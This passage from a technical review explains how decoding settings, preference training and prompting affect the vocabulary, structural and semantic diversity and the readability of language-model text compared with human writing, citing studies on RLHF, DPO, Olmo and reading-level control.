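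Only 459 of the 1,346 complete responses passed the researchers' checks on attention and time taken, but the main comparison used all 1,346. People who called themselves experts on a topic did worst on the questions, which suggests that some participants were careless. But carelessness alone would normally hide a difference between the summaries rather than create one. The questions could create a difference if they happened to cover details that the human summaries explained better.

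Both studies used GPT-4 to summarize abstracts, and in both, its summaries had easier readability scores than the human ones. Readers of the GPT-4 summaries did better on one comprehension test in the first study and worse on one in the second. Some of this difference may come from the human summaries, which were scientists' dense statements in *PNAS* in the first study and summaries meant for the public in the second. Readability scores don't reveal the difference in comprehension because they don't measure whether a summary explains what its readers need to know.

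## Experiments that change settings, training or prompts

A gap between model-written and human-written text could come from a limit of language models in general or from how people train and use them. Researchers have investigated this by changing the decoding settings, the training or the prompt. They found that vocabulary variety is easy to change, and some settings push it far above human levels. Variety in sentence structure and meaning responds much less to settings and prompts, and training on human preferences often reduces it.

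### How decoding settings change the next word

The same model can produce endless repetition or nonsense depending on its decoding settings, which control how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. These settings are a major reason that TTR ranged from 0.10 to 1.00 in the RAID collection. The table shows how some of them affect three possible words after "The boat was" in a text that has already used "slow."

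| Setting | "slow" | "old" | "late" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Top-p 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Repetition penalty 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Temperature rescales all three probabilities, while top-p drops "late" and rescales the other two.

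The repetition penalty changes the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Scores of 20.0, 19.3 and 18.2 would produce the first row of the table. If a token has already appeared, the usual method divides its score by the penalty (or multiplies, if the score is negative). A penalty of 1.05 lowers the score of "slow" from 20.0 to 19.0, which is enough to make "old" more likely. A penalty of 1.2 lowers it to 16.7, which leaves "slow" little chance of being chosen. The same penalty applies to "the" and "of", even though English text needs to repeat them.

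High temperatures are risky because real models choose among many thousands of tokens. Suppose the three words share 99 percent of the probability, and 100,000 unsuitable tokens share the other 1 percent equally. At a temperature of 1.1, the unsuitable tokens' share rises to about 4 percent. At 1.3 it is 25 percent, so one token in four makes no sense. Setting top-p to 0.95 at the normal temperature removes all the unsuitable tokens and keeps the three good words.

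### Forcing vocabulary variety up

Dubois and colleagues measured these effects with prompts for 2,000 RAID texts. They ran Llama-3.2-3B, a 2024 base model, on the prompts under 37 settings, some of which appear below.

| Writer or setting | MTLD | Types used once | Zipf exponent | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95 | 34.9% | 1.20 | 14 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 28 | 30.6% | 1.40 | 2.6 |
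| Temperature 0.9 | 70 | 36.1% | 1.19 | 11 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 121 | 38.1% | 1.12 | 38 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 685 | 38.9% | 1.02 | 612 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 15,265 | 32.5% | 0.91 | 14,476 |
| Top-p 0.5 | 29 | 30.8% | 1.39 | 2.7 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 84 | 36.4% | 1.19 | 19 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 428 | 38.2% | 1.10 | 108 |
| Repetition penalty 1.15 | 3,020 | 34.9% | 1.08 | 383 |
| η-sampling 0.0001 | 93 | 36.5% | 1.18 | 17 |

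A higher Zipf exponent means the most common words make up more of the text. Perplexity measures how hard the text is to predict. A perplexity of 14 means predicting each token was, on average, about as hard as guessing among 14 equally likely tokens.

Vocabulary variety passed the human level between temperatures of 0.9 and 1.0, so even this small model can match or exceed people's variety. Overall, η-sampling matched human text most closely. It drops only very unlikely tokens and lowers its cutoff when the next token is less predictable.

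Model text can match human text on one measure and still differ greatly from it in other ways. With a repetition penalty of 1.15, the share of distinct words used only once was the same as in the human texts, but MTLD was 32 times as high. That share also rises and then falls as temperature increases, so both ordinary prose and nonsense can score close to the human value.

Dubois and colleagues report that text contains grammatical errors and even switches languages when the settings force diversity too high, and repeats the same phrases when diversity is too low. Output with diversity scores in the human range was generally fluent and coherent.

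Guo and colleagues varied the temperature for their six instruction-tuned models and found a milder version of the same effect. Higher temperatures made the stories' vocabulary more varied, with only a small loss of relevance to the prompt. But variety in meaning showed no consistent change, and variety in sentence structure mostly fluctuated, though it fell for OLMo and Falcon. Changing decoding settings can therefore close a gap in vocabulary variety without closing the gaps in meaning and sentence structure.

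### What each stage of training changes

After pretraining, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example requests and answers. Preference training then trains the model on judgments about which of two answers is better. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Guo and colleagues used the story task to test versions of OLMo that its developers had released from different stages of training. Vocabulary variety started very high, because an untrained model produces random tokens, and dropped sharply by the first saved version. It rose through the rest of pretraining and was still rising at the end, while variety in sentence structure and meaning leveled off early. Supervised fine-tuning changed little. DPO then increased vocabulary variety and reduced variety in sentence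 structure.

Similarly, the tuned versions of the other five models used more varied words than their base versions but less varied structures and meanings. Variety fell more in structure than in meaning. This fits the news comparison, in which the tuned models of 2025 used a narrower range of constructions than the base models of 2023. Comparing each tuned model with its own base version gives stronger evidence about tuning than the news comparison does.

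Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, studied an older form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. For each of 500 Reddit posts, the researchers generated 16 summaries with a version of LLaMA 7B that had only supervised fine-tuning and 16 with a version that also had RLHF.

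RLHF mainly reduced variety among summaries of the same post, which were much more alike in both word sequences and meaning. Variety fell only slightly when the researchers compared one summary from each of the 500 posts. A third measure, which checks whether sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference in either comparison.

Guo and colleagues found that preference training increased vocabulary variety, while Kirk and colleagues found that it reduced the variety of word sequences. Guo and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the studies' different tasks. Their study also compared one story from each prompt rather than many answers to the same prompt, and it tested DPO rather than RLHF.

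### Why rewarding preferred answers narrows the output

If a model's only goal in training is a high reward, its best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. Kirk and colleagues used

R = reward model's score − β × divergence,

where the divergence (the Kullback-Leibler, or KL, divergence) measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best result gives each answer a probability proportional to

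(old probability) × e^(score/β).

Suppose a model writes one of three summaries of a post, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. With β at 0.05, the value in the study, each drop of 0.1 in score divides a summary's weight by e², or about 7.4. The probabilities become 0.885, 0.105 and 0.010. People might consider all three summaries good, but the model would now write the first one almost nine times out of ten.

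Combining many people's preferences into one score can have a similar effect. If 60 percent of raters prefer plain summaries and 40 percent prefer detailed ones, a reward model may score plain summaries slightly higher every time. Training then pushes the model to write plain summaries well over 60 percent of the time.

According to the formula, a stronger penalty should preserve more variety. With β at 0.5, the first summary in the example would have a probability of only 0.47. But when Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, both the quality of the summaries and their variety for each post fell. The formula describes the ideal end point of training, which real training may not reach.

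The reward model doesn't explain the whole loss of variety either. The researchers had the version without RLHF write 16 summaries of each post and used the reward model to pick the best. Across different posts, the chosen summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the ordinary ones. Selecting good answers therefore doesn't have to make a model's writing more uniform across subjects, even with the same reward model.

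### The effect of the training examples

The choice of training examples may matter as much as the training method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared three sets of models built from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base. The Think models reason at length before answering, and their fine-tuning examples came from only two other models. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and were then trained on examples from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base, without fine-tuning or DPO.

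The table shows how much each stage changed variety in meaning, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. Each model answered every prompt 16 times.

| Models | After fine-tuning | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

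Fine-tuning on the broader examples recovered some of the variety that the narrower examples had removed. DPO then reduced variety much more in the Instruct models, which had more left to lose. No single method, such as DPO, therefore explains the whole loss. The RL-Zero result also shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always cause a large loss, though these models' stories were no better than the base model's. The models may have kept their variety because the training, which had no reward for creative writing, barely changed how they wrote stories.

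On story prompts, the Think model's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its 16 stories per prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 clearly different stories, compared with 6.9 for the base model. The college applicants' statements likewise became more varied in wording and less varied in ideas.

The rise in word variety may partly reflect too low a temperature for the base model. Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. In Dubois and colleagues' study, the base version of Llama had an MTLD of only 28 to 39 at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, so the Olmo base model may have been repeating itself too. Guo and colleagues also used 0.6, which raises the same doubt about their finding that tuning makes vocabulary more varied. Running each model at its recommended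 temperature would be a fairer test.

### Counting only the good outputs

A base model's stories may differ from one another partly because many of them are bad. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore counted variety only to the extent that the outputs were good. For two stories, their score is

quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity).

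GPT-4.1 mini judged quality and similarity on scales from 0 to 1. If two base-model stories have a quality of 0.3 each and a similarity of 0.2, they score 0.3 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.07. If two tuned-model stories have a quality of 0.8 each and a similarity of 0.6, they score 0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.26. The tuned model gets the higher score even though its stories are much more alike.

The researchers found this pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 on 100 story prompts. Before they adjusted for quality, the preference-tuned models' stories were 4.6 standard deviations less varied than the base models' stories. After the adjustment, the preference-tuned models' stories were 1.5 standard deviations more varied. Their word sequences were also more varied, as in the Olmo 3 stories.

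Someone who needs several usable stories would therefore do better with a tuned model. But the score counts quality twice, once for each story in a pair, so a large gain in quality can hide a large loss of variety. Shypula and colleagues separated quality from variety in a second experiment, in which models wrote programs. Among programs that ran correctly, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than models with only supervised fine-tuning. The preference-tuned models still did better overall because more of their programs ran correctly.

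Karouzos and colleagues made a similar check on tasks with verifiable answers. When they counted only correct outputs, 83 percent of the loss in variety remained on one instruction-following test and 38 percent remained on a coding test. Removing mistakes therefore explains some of the loss, but how much depends heavily on the task.

Neither study included human writers in these comparisons. A tuned model can produce more useful variety than its base version and still produce much less than a group of competent people, whose stories may be both good and varied.

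### Asking for a reading level

In 2023, Farajidizaji and colleagues tested how well models follow requests for easier or harder text. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B paraphrase 4,724 short passages at eight reading levels, from "extremely difficult to read" to easy enough for an 11-year-old. Each level corresponded to a range of Flesch scores.

The order of the paraphrases' scores usually roughly matched the order of the requested levels, with a rank correlation of 0.875 for GPT-3.5 and 0.733 for Llama 2. But only 23 percent of GPT-3.5's paraphrases and 21 percent of Llama 2's fell in the requested range. Copying the original passage eight times would have achieved 12.5 percent. Having GPT-3.5 paraphrase its own paraphrase raised its accuracy by only 1 point.

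The original text had a strong influence on the result. For GPT-3.5's easiest level, where the target was 95, the best-fitting line was

new score = 0.36 × original score + 50.3.

On average, a harder passage that started at 40 would therefore end up at about 65, and an easier one that started at 80 would end up at about 79, so both would miss the target. The prompts described the levels in words without giving the Flesch formula, so some paraphrases may have suited the intended readers even though they missed the range.

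Witte and colleagues aimed for a Flesch score of at least 50 and sentences of 20 words or fewer in guidance documents from Historic England, a public body that helps protect the country's historic places. They tested ordinary ChatGPT and HAZEL, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that they fine-tuned on excerpts revised by hand.

The table gives the averages for a sample of the published guidance and for text that each chatbot edited or wrote. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the Flesch and Flesch-Kincaid averages in the same way as for the news articles.

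| Text | Flesch | Flesch-Kincaid | Dale-Chall | Words per sentence (estimated) | Syllables per word (estimated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published guidance | 30.6 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 26 | 1.77 |
| ChatGPT | 31.6 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 19 | 1.85 |
| HAZEL | 37.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 21 | 1.76 |

Both chatbots missed the Flesch target by a wide margin. ChatGPT appears to have met the sentence limit on average. Its shorter sentences should have raised the Flesch score by about 7.5 points, but its longer words offset about 6.5 of those points. HAZEL kept words at about their original length, so it kept more of the gain from shorter sentences. These estimates are rough because the samples may not cover exactly the same passages.

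A copyeditor who knew the organization's style rated HAZEL's text slightly higher than the other chatbot's for readability and accessibility (4.07 against 3.89 out of 5) but lower for clarity (3.73 against 4.00). With one editor and 25 samples, these differences are too small to show which chatbot did better.

A research summary in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) concludes that models move text toward a requested reading level but often miss it or change the meaning, or both. More specific instructions can help. In *Can LLMs Control Readability?*, Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe (2026) asked models for Arabic text at levels of the CEFR, a European scale for language learners. Ordinary prompts gave weak control, but when prompts also restricted the vocabulary, agreement between the requested level and the level predicted by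 an automatic readability program rose to 0.99. That program may rely heavily on vocabulary, so tests with learners would be more convincing.

*Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) used a program trained on eye-tracking data to adjust the probability of each possible token as the model generated text. The adjustment changed readers' eye movements and how difficult they found the text.

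Small differences in reading level are harder to produce than large ones. In *DLM-SWAI* (2026), three judges sorted texts that a model had written at three levels. They recognized 92 percent of the elementary texts, but 57 percent of the intermediate and 60 percent of the advanced ones. Guessing would get 33 percent right. One judge got 90 percent right overall and another 48 percent, so some of the errors were probably the judges' rather than the model's.

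### Style instructions and fine-tuning

When Guo and colleagues added "be as creative as possible" to the story prompt, variety in words, structure and meaning barely changed for any of the six models. A more detailed request might work better, since this one didn't say what should vary.

Showing a model the writer's own text doesn't always make it match the writer's style. In the comparison by Reinhart and colleagues, the tuned models overused participial clauses even when they had a 500-word sample to match.

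Fine-tuning can teach some habits more directly, as HAZEL's shorter words suggest, but it doesn't always work. Farajidizaji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on ChatGPT's paraphrases, labeled with their actual Flesch scores, and then asked it for paraphrases with exact scores. Only 16 percent were in the right range, a smaller share than without fine-tuning. It may be harder for a model to learn what a numerical score means than to imitate edited examples.

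These experiments don't establish whether fine-tuning on one author's work can close the gaps in vocabulary and syntax. To test that, researchers could fine-tune a current model on part of an author's work and have it write on the subjects of the remaining texts. Comparing its output with the author's texts, and with an untuned model's output from the same prompts, would show which of the author's habits the tuned model had learned.

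### Matching an average and matching a spread

A model can match the average of human writing without matching its spread, and better control over reading level could make this problem worse. Across the eight levels requested in the paraphrasing results, the spread of the paraphrases was 54 to 83 percent of the originals'. These figures come from best-fitting lines, in which the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the new spread to the old one. For GPT-3.5's easiest level, the slope was 0.36 and the correlation 0.663, so the ratio was 0.36/0.663, or 54 percent. A model that hit one fixed target exactly every time would reduce the spread to zero. To reproduce the variety of a human collection, a user would have to request different levels for different texts, in about the same proportions as people write them.

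For the story task, Guo and colleagues estimated how much of the models' sentence structure fell within the range found in human stories, a measure of how well the models matched typical human writing. They also estimated how much of the human structure fell within the models' range, a measure of how well the models covered the full range of human writing.

| Model | Model sentences within the human range | Human sentences within the model's range |
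| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 99.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemma | 99.1% | 38.0% |
| OLMo | 99.7% | 39.4% |
| Mistral | 99.2% | 65.9% |
| Falcon | 99.6% | 75.0% |
| Qwen | 99.5% | 75.3% |

Almost every model-written sentence had a structure that a person might have used, but the models missed between a quarter and nearly two-thirds of the range of structures that people used. Parsing errors in the Reddit stories may exaggerate this gap, and a temperature of 0.6 probably narrowed the models' range. But all six models ran at that temperature and were compared with the same human stories, and Qwen still covered more than twice as much of the human range as Llama. Such a large difference between models of similar size suggests that development choices affect how much of the human range a model covers.
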